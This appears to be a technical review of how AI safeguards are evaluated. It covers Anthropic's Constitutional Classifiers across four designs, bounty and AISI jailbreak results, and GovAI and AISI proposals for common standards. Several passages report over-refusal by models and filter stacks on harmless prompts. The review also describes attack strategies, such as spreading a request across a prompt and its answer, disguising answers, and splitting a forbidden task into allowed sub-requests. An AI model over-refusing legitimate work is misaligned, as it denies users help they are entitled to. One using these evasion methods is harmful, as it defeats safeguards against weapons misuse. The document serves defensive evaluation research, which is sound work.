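None of this casts doubt on the large results, such as the fall from 74% to 3% with the guard model. It matters more for a 7-point gap between a prediction and a measurement. Random grading errors also lower composition estimates, because one harmful answer wrongly marked harmless removes that request from the list of shared failures. But the grader adds much less randomness than the search does. When the team graded the same answers twice, the labels had an average correlation of 0.93, compared with 0.62 between two searches.

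A worse choice of grader could have invalidated the experiment's results. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) gave eight language models the same instructions and the same 900 answers to label as refusal, evasive, compliant or gibberish. The share labelled compliant ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%, depending on the model. On a second set of 900 answers, Llama 3.1 8B labelled none of the answers compliant, yet it agreed with the reference grader 78% of the time because most of the answers were plain refusals.

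The small graders mostly labelled harmful answers as evasive when the answers were framed as fiction or a historical account. That is a serious weakness in a test like Alotaibi and Ahmed's, where the attack works by adding such framing. Bin Safi suggests publishing the number of answers each grader puts in each category, which makes it easy to spot a category that one grader rarely uses and others use often. Even without the three weakest graders, the highest compliance rate was about twice the lowest.

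A grader's errors can differ between attacks as well as between systems. Chouldechova and colleagues note that attacks with meaningless suffixes may produce rambling answers that graders wrongly count as successes. In the table of fixed and adaptive attacks, the figures in the suffix column could be slightly too high for that reason, while those in the adaptive column are probably too low.

### The second model

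Llama 2 resists the first attack much better than Vicuna. Only 15% of requests succeeded without a safeguard, too few for several of the measurements to work. The three control correlations were 0.504, 0.237 and 0.171, which varied too much to serve as a baseline. The team notes that no pair was above the control after two runs, but that this no longer held after the third.

The full stack let through none of 300 attempts, and the guard model alone let through 1.3%. Llama 2 on its own refused half of the matched harmless prompts. The full stack refused all of them, along with all 400 prompts from OR-Bench, so blocking every attempt does not show that it is secure in any useful sense.

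Without the guard model, the composition estimate was 1.3% and the measured rate was 6.3%, so the estimate was too low, as it had been on Vicuna. The priming prompt alone had let through 5.3%, so adding the five other safeguards brought no improvement.

Attacks on Llama 2 succeeded 50% of the time with the aggregator and 15% without it. Most of the difference came from the prompts. When the team tried the prompts found against the aggregator on the undefended model, 42% succeeded. The attack had found stronger prompts by searching for ones that survived small alterations. The 15% rate therefore understated the undefended model's vulnerability, since an attacker could use the same kind of search against it.

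Vicuna and Llama 2 both date from 2023 and have about 7 billion parameters, so the exact rates do not show how current products would perform. Each attack also used a single message, and both attack methods followed fixed procedures, whereas a human attacker could switch strategies. The findings about how to test safeguards are likely to stay useful longer than the rates, particularly the need to include a control without safeguards and to test the assembled stack.

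Even those methods give little information about a safeguard that almost never fails. If it misses one of 100 requests, its correlation with any other safeguard depends on that one request. If it misses none, the correlation is undefined. For the stack that let through none of 300 attempts, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1% on its failure rate, but only for this search and these requests. Even then the limit is rough, because the attempts were three runs on the same 100 requests.

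Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore suggest two easy checks before such a study. The attack should sometimes succeed against the undefended model, and the model should answer a reasonable share of the harmless prompts. Llama 2 came close to failing both checks. Current frontier models with their safeguards on would often fail the first, as Luo and Han found in their pilot runs, so researchers would need a stronger attack to measure how the parts of such a stack fail together.

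## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, from separate filters to one system

Anthropic has paid outsiders to create attacks strong enough to test its safeguards. Its Constitutional Classifiers block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Anthropic had redesigned them three times by January 2026. For each of the four designs, people attacked the complete system, including the model and its refusal training.

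### A filter on each side of the model

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first design. The design starts from a constitution, a list of plain-language rules that define allowed and forbidden content. A language model writes harmful and harmless examples to fit the rules, and the team translates them, rewords them or puts them in the form of known jailbreaks. The team then trains two classifiers on the results, an input classifier that reads the prompt and an output classifier that reads only the answer. After every token, the output classifier estimates whether the full answer will be harmful, so it can cut the answer off partway through.

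In the first test, about 183 people spent a total of more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype. They were given ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, defined as a single method that got detailed answers to all ten. An answer counted if it scored at least half as high as the answers of a model without safety training. None of the 113 reports contained successful answers to all ten questions, though nine contained them for more than six. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it far too strict to use.

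The team then built a more practical version. Its refusal rate was 0.38 percentage points higher than that of the model alone, or about 19 more refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and it used 23.7% more computing power. It cut the success rate of automatically generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%.

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration system with eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got the system to answer all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Participants had some help that a criminal would lack, because an automated grader gave them quick feedback on whether an answer was good enough and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. Still, the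 prototype had withstood a similar number of hours of attack. If the demonstration used the more practical version, as its focus on chemical weapons suggests, that version's much lower refusal rate may partly explain why the demonstration was broken and the prototype was not.

Sharma and colleagues also replayed a 10% sample of the prompts from the prototype's test against parts of the stack. About 16% got a harmful answer from a model with no safety training. Refusal training cut this to 14%, adding the input classifier cut it to 2%, and adding the output classifier cut it to 0.5%. The participants had written their prompts to get past the whole stack, often by rewording a question until it sounded innocent. Such a prompt gives the model little reason to refuse, which helps explain why refusal training made so little difference here. Participants who faced only the input classifier would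 have written different prompts, so the 2% doesn't show how well that classifier would do alone.

One apparent universal jailbreak came from a software error, not from a fault in either classifier. The system kept sending up to 128 tokens of an answer after the output classifier had flagged it. Scoring the classifiers on stored text could not have revealed this error.

### Exchanges that look harmless in halves

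Further testing in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found two kinds of attack that got past separate filters. In one, the prompt scatters a harmful request through harmless material, and the model puts the pieces together only when it answers. In the other, the model disguises its answer, sometimes in terms that make sense only to someone who has read the prompt. The input classifier then gets a prompt with no visible harmful request, and the output classifier gets an answer that seems to be about something else, so "harmless" is a reasonable label for each text on its own.

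Separate benchmarks of labelled prompts and labelled answers could miss this problem however large they were, because the harm is in the combination of prompt and answer. The formula for joint misses doesn't help either, because the two classifiers read different texts.

The disguises make the model less capable. Without them, Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 74.2% of the questions on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Under two attacks of this general kind, it correctly answered 32.3% and 49%. Cunningham and colleagues find the gap between the two attacks worrying because it suggests that attackers could develop disguises that reduce the model's ability even less.

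To fix this, the team replaced both filters with an exchange classifier. It first checks the prompt alone. Then, as the model writes, it checks each new batch of tokens together with the conversation so far. The team didn't have to train it specially, because their usual input classifier worked well when given the whole exchange.

Anthropic tested these later designs with human attackers, using eight questions. This report uses "serious vulnerability" for what the paper calls a high-risk vulnerability, an attack that gets answers to more than five of the questions, each scoring at least half as high as an unguarded model's answer. Attackers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts against a new implementation of the separate filters, and two in 226,000 attempts against the exchange classifier. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours to find.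 Only one of the exchange classifier's two vulnerabilities worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours to find.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* says this cut successful jailbreaks by more than half. The rate did fall by 53%, but a count of two is very uncertain. The classifiers also differ in size as well as in the text they read. The old output classifier was a smaller model than Claude 3.5 Haiku, on which Anthropic based the exchange classifier. Sharma and colleagues had found that larger classifiers catch more attacks, so some of the improvement may come from the larger model.

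Even without these counts, there is a reason for a classifier to read the prompt and answer together. If an answer's meaning depends on context, a classifier can't reliably recover that meaning without the prompt.

### Screening in two stages

The exchange classifier took 50% more compute to run than the separate filters. To reduce this, the team put a smaller classifier, about a third of the size, in front of a new exchange classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The small one reads all traffic and passes about 10% of it to the large one, which decides whether to refuse. As in OpenAI's two-tier monitor, a false alarm in the first stage only uses some extra compute.

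The new system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. Most of the saving came from the newer model and more efficient software, which would have cut compute to a third even without the first stage.

Two stages in a row protect less than two filters that can each block. Suppose the first stage misses 2% of harmful exchanges and the second 5%, and their misses are unrelated. If each could block on its own, only 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.1% would get past both. In the two-stage design an exchange gets through if either stage misses it, so the share is

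1 − 0.98 × 0.95 = 6.9%.

The first stage can save money, but it can't stop anything that the second would have let through. Shared misses are an advantage here, because if both stages missed the same attacks, only 5% would get through. The first stage therefore has to flag very readily, and the team set its threshold so that it caught the vast majority of attacks in the team's internal collections.

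### A probe and a classifier together

The small first-stage classifier still accounted for about 77% of the two-stage system's compute. The last design replaces it with a probe, which multiplies the protected model's activations from every layer by learned weights and adds up the results to score each token. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that such a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters would need about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

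Training the probe is difficult because the labels apply to whole exchanges, while the probe has to score an answer as the model writes it. If two exchanges begin with the same harmless text and only one later turns harmful, ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of one half throughout the shared opening. Scoring harmless text that high would be a problem in a system where one high score can end an answer.

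The team changed the training in two ways. First, it averaged the scores over 16 tokens, so that a single odd token couldn't trigger a flag. It then weighted the training error at each position t by

w(t) = exp(z(t)/τ) / Σ exp(z(s)/τ),

where z(t) is the averaged score, the sum runs over all positions s in the exchange, and τ is 1. A position with a score of 3 gets about 148 times the weight of one with a score of −2. The probe can therefore give a harmless opening a low score at almost no penalty, while a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange costs it a great deal.

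The team compared the probe with the classifiers on about 7,000 stored exchanges from human attackers whose work it had never used for training. It set every threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. At this setting, about 1.4% of the attacks got past the probe. The probe did better than the small classifier from the two-stage system and almost as well as the large one. It also flagged harmless scientific requests more often, a problem that the 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat doesn't reflect.

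All the rates from this analysis may be too low. The team graded the complete answer but counted an attack as stopped if a flag came at any point, even if the user would already have read most of the harmful text.

Averaging the scores of the probe and the large classifier worked much better than using either alone, while averaging those of the two external classifiers brought only a modest gain. Cunningham and colleagues attribute this to how the scores rank the stored exchanges. The rankings from the probe and the large classifier differ more than those from the two external classifiers, which suggests that the probe detects different signs of harm.

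The rank correlation is indirect evidence because it covers all the scores, not just the misses near the threshold. The combination's lower success rate is more direct evidence. The team tuned the weights on the same exchanges it used to report the result, which makes the combination look somewhat better than it would on new data. This probably matters little for the probe and the large classifier, since equal weights did almost as well.

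The source of the exchanges may matter more. Many of the attackers were presumably trying to get past external classifiers, and none could have targeted a probe that didn't exist yet. Their attacks would then be unusually hard for the external classifiers to catch, and the probe would seem to complement those classifiers better than it would against someone trying to beat both. Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiments showed that the failures of separate safeguards can reveal little about an attack on the assembled stack.

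In the production system, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe scores every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier based on Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the raw scores of the two:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

If the probe gives 3 and the classifier −1, the final score is 1.2, so a confident probe can outweigh a mildly negative classifier. A confident classifier can also outweigh a mildly negative probe, but only on exchanges that the probe has sent on. If the probe's score is too low, the exchange never reaches the classifier, even if the classifier would have caught the attack. This did little harm on the stored exchanges, where a similar arrangement let through fewer attacks than the large classifier alone and used about a hundredth of the compute.

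### The four designs under human attack

In the final test, people attacked the production system for about 1,736 hours and made 198,000 attempts. They found one serious vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, and no universal jailbreak. The table compares all four designs and shows how much computing each uses relative to the separate filters.

| Design and protected model | Computing cost | Refusals on production traffic | Serious vulnerabilities | Rate per 1,000 attempts | 95% interval for the rate |
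|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 | 0.01871 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Exchange classifier, Claude Opus 4 | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.00885 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Two stages, Claude Opus 4 | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.00878 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Probe and classifier, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.00505 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

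The reduction in computing is the most reliable result, because it doesn't depend on a few rare events. Anthropic estimates that the final system would add about 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4.

How much refusals fell depends on which earlier design the final system is compared with. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% for the 2025 version to 0.05%. Compared with the separate filters in the table, the drop is about a third. Both designs in between refused fewer queries than the final system. The two-stage design would refuse about 360 per million, and the final system about 500. The 0.05% comes from a shadow deployment in December 2025, in which the system scored real traffic in the background. It counts every query the system flagged, including any that were harmful, so the false refusal rate may be a little lower. The other rates come from the first week after each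 design's deployment.

The falling rates are much weaker evidence of improved security than they appear. The intervals in the table assume that vulnerabilities turn up independently and at a constant rate (a Poisson distribution), and all four overlap. Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, so comparing the designs directly is more informative. The final design received 22% of the attempts made on the first and final designs combined. If the two were equally secure, we would expect the final design to have about three of their 14 vulnerabilities, and it would have one or none about 15% of the time. If the last two designs were equally secure, a difference at least as favourable to the final one as the one observed would arise about half the time.

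The true uncertainty is even larger because the attempts weren't independent. One person may send thousands of variations on one idea, and a single talented participant can change the count.

The finding of no universal jailbreak is also only weak evidence of improvement. Attackers found four universal jailbreaks in the separate filters. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.1 on average, with about a one-in-three chance of producing none.

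The bounty programme for the two-stage design also found no universal jailbreak, in 569,000 attempts. If the old rate had still held, it would have found about three, and the chance of finding none would have been only about 4%. Yet Cunningham and colleagues note that expert attackers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for that system, with substantial effort and automated tools. The programme's result therefore reflects only what its own participants could do.

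The tests also differed in other ways. Before testing the last two designs, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the maximum reward to $35,000 and gave participants sample questions with their grading criteria. These changes should have made attackers more effective. But Anthropic also cut the rewards for attacks that answered only some of the questions, which may have discouraged participants from reporting attacks that answered six or seven. Attempts no longer used up credits, so participants may have sent more careless ones, which would lower the rate per thousand. The direction of the net effect is unclear.

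The protected model also changed between tests. Cunningham and colleagues think this matters little for the first comparison, because the classifiers provide most of the protection. The replayed prompts from 2025 partly support this view. The model matters more for the final design, because the probe reads that model's activations and would need retraining for another one.

The paper also reports that 30 hours was the longest time to a first serious vulnerability of any design. With only one vulnerability, the shortest time is the time that one took, but the shortest of 13 times would tend to be lower even if all the designs were equally hard to break.

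### Later results on deployed versions

Davies describes how the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has found attacks on Constitutional Classifiers and worked with Anthropic to fix the vulnerabilities. AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports that an automated attack produced a universal jailbreak of the classifiers, although the attack took months of research and the classifiers are meant to stop less skilled attackers. AISI's announcement does not specify which version of the classifiers was attacked, so the result may not apply to the design with the probe.

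Anthropic has also extended its classifiers to cybersecurity. The classifiers on Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, deliberately blocked many requests that were probably harmless, to leave a wide safety margin. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers still got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic withdrew the model for more than two weeks.

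Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and it regards the bypass as minor. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests. As with OpenAI's retest of GPT-5.6, the 99% figure applies only to an attack the company already knew about.

People can disagree about whether a model has been jailbroken. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed success shortly after the launch and that Anthropic said it wasn't a real jailbreak. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 with its fixed attacks.

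The biology classifier had the opposite problem, blocking too much legitimate work. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how the company rewrote the constitution with expert advice, set out the harmless uses in more detail and retrained the classifier. Anthropic checked that the new version still generally triggered on harmful material. Each such change produces a system that earlier attackers never tested.

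A classifier also protects only the traffic it runs on. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its biological-weapons classifiers had been off for contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. The Next Web put the number of chats at 133 million (*Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). Red-teaming the system with its classifiers on would not have exposed this gap.

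The most detailed later tests concern Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model reports that testers from Trajectory Labs found no universal jailbreak in about 74 hours and 6,500 requests. Another firm, 10a Labs, ran 6,700 prompts and got nothing an attacker could use as a weapon. Gray Swan's automated attacker obtained useful information on two of 200 questions, both dual-use.

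These tests are too small to rule out rare failures. If serious vulnerabilities were found at the same rate as for the separate filters in 2025, 6,500 attempts would find about 0.1 on average. The comparison is rough, because the domain was different and one request from a professional may be as effective as many from an amateur.

Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks. In ten of them, the testers divided a forbidden task into requests that were each defensive or educational, and therefore allowed. Fable 5.1 never received the overall goal. Four of the ten attempts led to a working exploit. In all four, a second, weaker model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do as well without Fable's help.

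The exchange classifier solved the problem of prompts and answers that look harmless when checked separately. Dividing a harmful task among several conversations and two models raises a similar problem on a larger scale, because no single exchange contains the harm. Anthropic also looks for patterns of misuse afterward, which might catch some of these attempts, but an attack success rate for single exchanges can't measure how many it catches.

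## A proposed common standard for safeguards against biological misuse

Anthropic tested its classifiers with its own eight questions and definition of a serious vulnerability, while OpenAI tested GPT-5.6's safeguards with different tasks. An official who reads both sets of results can't tell which company's model would be harder to misuse, or whether either is protected well enough to be sold. In June 2026, Bhuvana Sudarshan and Luca Righetti proposed a solution for biology in *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). They write that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work, how they compare across models and deployments, or how they should be strengthened as models become more capable.

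Governments already have to make such judgements. According to SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, officials who worried about Claude Fable's safeguards after its release had to improvise and passed on their concerns informally.

### Seven recommendations

The table lists the recommendations and the kind of evidence each one calls for.

| Recommendation | What the evidence covers |
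|---|---|
| 1. Report results on shared benchmarks by category of biological risk, with false positives on benign prompts | Plain prompts, usually sent to the model and its filters together |
| 2. Report in a standard way how easily attackers can bypass the safeguards, and how well the model performs when they do | Attack classes if the attacks are fixed, or the assembled stack if testers adapt |
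| 3. Judge each major deployment configuration, not each model once | The whole deployment |
| 4. Specify how requirements rise as the model gives more biological help | The model's abilities, not its safeguards |
| 5. Report how new findings lead to reassessment and updates | The whole deployment over time |
| 6. Introduce trusted access for vetted researchers | One component, the vetting of users |
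| 7. Add oversight wherever trusted users face fewer restrictions | Components outside the conversation, such as account monitoring |

NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) describes a project that similarly distinguishes what an evaluator tests (a model, a configured system, a set of safeguards, or the effect of AI on people's performance) from the conclusions the results can support.

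SecureBio's BioTIER benchmark already meets much of the first recommendation. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 models on 398 high-risk or dual-use prompts and 144 harmless prompts that any model should answer. Refusal rates on the risky prompts ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3% of the harmless prompts, the lowest share of any model.

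A high overall refusal rate can also hide a weakness on one theme. The four best models, all from Anthropic, refused 94% to 96% of the risky prompts overall but answered up to 83% of those on one high-risk theme. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt on that theme.

BioTIER includes no jailbreaks, and it counts any substantive answer, even a wrong one, as a failure to refuse. The second recommendation would fill part of this gap by requiring developers to report the model's performance after a bypass, because disguising a request can make the model much less useful, as Anthropic found with Claude Opus 4.

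The fourth recommendation is necessary because safeguards don't automatically improve as models become more capable. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, AISI compared models' scores on difficult science questions with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. Differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. AISI attributes strong safeguards mainly to the effort companies put into them.

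The fifth is included because results can also go out of date within weeks. Marshall and colleagues retested four models on July 2, 2026, with the same prompts and grading.

| Model | Risky prompts refused, first run | July 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |

In the first run, none of Gemini's refusals came from a filter in Google's service, but in July nearly all of them did. The share of harmless prompts that each model answered changed by no more than about two percentage points. A buyer who chose Grok over Gemini based on the first results would have had the model with weaker safeguards by July, at least on plain requests.

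The GovAI paper says that its recommendations are not a complete way to judge a deployment, since current evaluations mostly cover the model and leave out access controls and monitoring after release. It therefore outlines a preliminary framework of questions about the full stack and sketches how an evaluator could combine the answers into "safeguard levels", which would indicate whether a deployment has adequate protection against a given kind of attacker. The method of combining them will matter a great deal, because with an average, strict identity checks could hide a filter that anyone can get past.

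### From a policy to evidence

GovAI's recommendations are mostly about what developers report to others, while AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, cover how a developer reaches its own conclusion about its safeguards. The principles apply to every kind of misuse.

The process has five steps. First, the developer turns its policy into a requirement. For example, a rule against users carrying out cyberattacks becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent them from doing so. The requirement should preferably state which attackers the developer has in mind. Second, the developer lists its safeguards. System safeguards stop people who can use the model from getting harmful output, access safeguards keep dangerous users away from it, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two effective over time.

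In the third step, the developer gathers evidence from attacks on the whole stack or its parts, from fixed sets of prompts, and from automated attacks. Outsiders should produce some of this evidence or at least check it. The developer then plans regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks will appear. Finally, it decides whether the evidence and the plan justify the claim that the safeguards meet the requirement, and ideally shows its reasoning to outside critics.

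Two companies could follow all five of AISI's steps and still publish results that nobody can compare, because each writes its own requirement and picks its own tests. GovAI's shared benchmarks and standard reporting would address this. GovAI also asks for evidence on false positives and scientists' access, which AISI's steps don't include. A company could sensibly use both, building its argument with AISI's steps and reporting the results in GovAI's format.

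### How long experts need

By December 2025, AISI's experts had jailbroken every system they tested, so their success rate was not very informative. AISI therefore also measures how long the experts take to find a universal jailbreak.

| Target | Published | Expert time |
|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse, earlier of two models | December 2025 | 10 minutes |
| Biological misuse, model released six months later | December 2025 | Over 7 hours |
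| Biological misuse, one model | December 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Other harmful requests, same model | December 2025 | About 10 minutes |
| Biological misuse, recent models from two companies | December 2025 | About 30 minutes and 5 hours |
| Malicious cyber requests, GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 6 hours |

The first two rows are the basis for the 40-fold increase reported in AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The next three come from a talk by Davies, and the last from The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. GovAI has good reason to want results by category, given the difference between biology and other harms on a single model.

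The time needed to break each system shows how much harder one is to break than another, even if both eventually fail. Evaluators can also compare this time with how long an attacker is likely to spend. Timm and colleagues' dollar cost estimates serve a similar purpose for attackers who combine known techniques.

But Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric", and the 40-fold increase compares two different jobs. In the first test, the expert applied an attack that was already public, while the seven hours in the second test went into inventing one. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer to invent a similar attack, but once somebody publishes it, a novice may be able to use it within minutes until the developer fixes the flaw.

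Luck also affects how long a search takes. If two systems are equally hard to break and an expert has the same chance of success in every hour, a single search on the second system will still take at least ten times as long as one on the first about 9% of the time. AISI's published figures don't include a range for each system, so the tenfold gap between two companies' models is weaker evidence than it looks. AISI also cautions that a model's compliance may not indicate risk, because the answers may be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use.

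### Bans, reports and repairs

An expert's hours also don't reflect what happens to an account after suspicious requests. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) explains how a hypothetical developer could include this. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Three of the paper's six authors work at AISI.

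Testers keep their accounts, but the developer tells them when it would have banned them and adds time to their score for each ban. Actually banning them would leave them less time to look for jailbreaks and make the results vary more. The time added for each ban is how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, which a separate team measures. For example, if a tester finds a jailbreak in 20 hours and would have lost six accounts that each take 5 hours to replace, the adjusted time is 20 + 6 × 5 = 50 hours.

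AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* defends this kind of separate testing, arguing that evaluating all safeguards at once is often impractical. The separate results are then combined by adding times instead of multiplying miss rates, and this estimate can also be wrong. An attacker who buys accounts in bulk, or develops the jailbreak on another company's model, would need much less than 50 hours, while one who loses track of what worked after every ban might need more.

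A developer needs separate evidence of how quickly it can repair its safeguards. In the example, the developer retrains its model and classifiers every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks. It pays people who report jailbreaks, and it buys jailbreaks on black markets if a novice could afford them. It also commits to bringing risk down within a month of seeing it rise towards the limit, so the evaluation has to forecast risk a month ahead. Clymer and colleagues say the month is an arbitrary placeholder for the time a real developer would need.

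A quick repair to a safeguard may still be inadequate. AISI found a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final version, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

Developers also can't fix a flaw they don't know about. In September 2025 AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said that rewarding people who report safeguard bypasses could help, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports. They advised companies to set up proper processes first, because companies without them might mishandle the reports, according to Professional Security.

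Piao, Li and Woods, in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no established channel for reporting problems. Most of these vendors don't build frontier models, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, see a similar problem at the companies that do. They write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell them.

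### From hours to a decision

Clymer and colleagues judge whether 50 hours is enough by comparing it with the time the model would save. Suppose a dangerous project takes a novice 1,000 hours without AI and 400 hours with an unguarded model. With 50 hours of evasion the total is 450, so the model still helps people who would spend 450 hours on the project but not 1,000. If evasion took 700 hours, the total would be 1,100 and the model would save no time.

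Their full model replaces these single numbers with two curves. One gives a novice's chance of success after a given amount of work, and the other describes how much work different novices are willing to do. Combining the curves gives the expected harm with and without the AI model, and the difference is the risk that deployment adds. The developer releases the AI model only if that risk is below a limit set in advance, and keeps testing afterwards.

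This method connects test results to a decision more directly than a success rate does. But some of its inputs come from surveys of experts, who have little data on how long would-be attackers persist, so a developer could measure evasion time carefully and still get the risk badly wrong.

### Objections to a shared standard

One objection is that detailed results would expose commercial secrets or help attackers. AISI answers that developers need not share every detail with everyone and can publish a redacted version. Marshall and colleagues took a similar approach when they reported that most models fail on one theme but did not name it.

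Giving outside testers access raises the same worry about leaks and also makes demands on a company's staff. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) discuss both objections. They point out that evaluators often get little access, information or time, and propose a common way to describe levels of access, which would at least make clear how much a tester had been able to examine.

Cost is a serious objection to testing every configuration. GovAI limits the requirement to major configurations. Clymer and colleagues note that a developer needs to run the ban evaluation only once for a given set of identity checks, and they offer less laborious versions of their method. But expert attackers would still have to test each configuration that has different filters.

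Deployments also have different purposes, and *BioSecBench-Refusal* argues that an open consumer assistant should not have to meet the same standard as a platform for verified life scientists. BioTIER shows why a single pass mark would fail. Of its 398 risky prompts, 249 cover the most dangerous topics and 149 cover dual-use research that Marshall and colleagues think verified scientists should have access to. A scientific platform that followed this policy perfectly would refuse only 63% of the prompts and score lower than an overcautious chatbot. GovAI's third recommendation avoids this problem if evaluators set a separate target for each configuration. Somebody would still have to test the vetting of users, since Marshall and colleagues warn that users may share credentials and that an identity check can't establish intent.

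Developers might also tune their models to a shared benchmark. Marshall and colleagues withhold some prompts to detect this. SecureBio forbids companies to train on its evaluations and gives them only summary scores, so that they can't optimise for particular tasks. Giving only summary scores conflicts somewhat with GovAI's request for results by category, because detailed results help a company fix real gaps but also help it prepare for the test. If every company follows the same benchmark, they may also all miss the same dangers. Marshall and colleagues recommend varied attacks and regular revision of the risk categories to reduce this risk.

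A standard has little effect on models whose makers ignore it. DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model, answered 379 of BioTIER's 398 risky prompts. AISI responds that strong safeguards on the most capable systems can still delay the point at which dangerous help becomes cheap and widely available, giving governments time to prepare. The delay may be short. In July 2026, AISI estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity.
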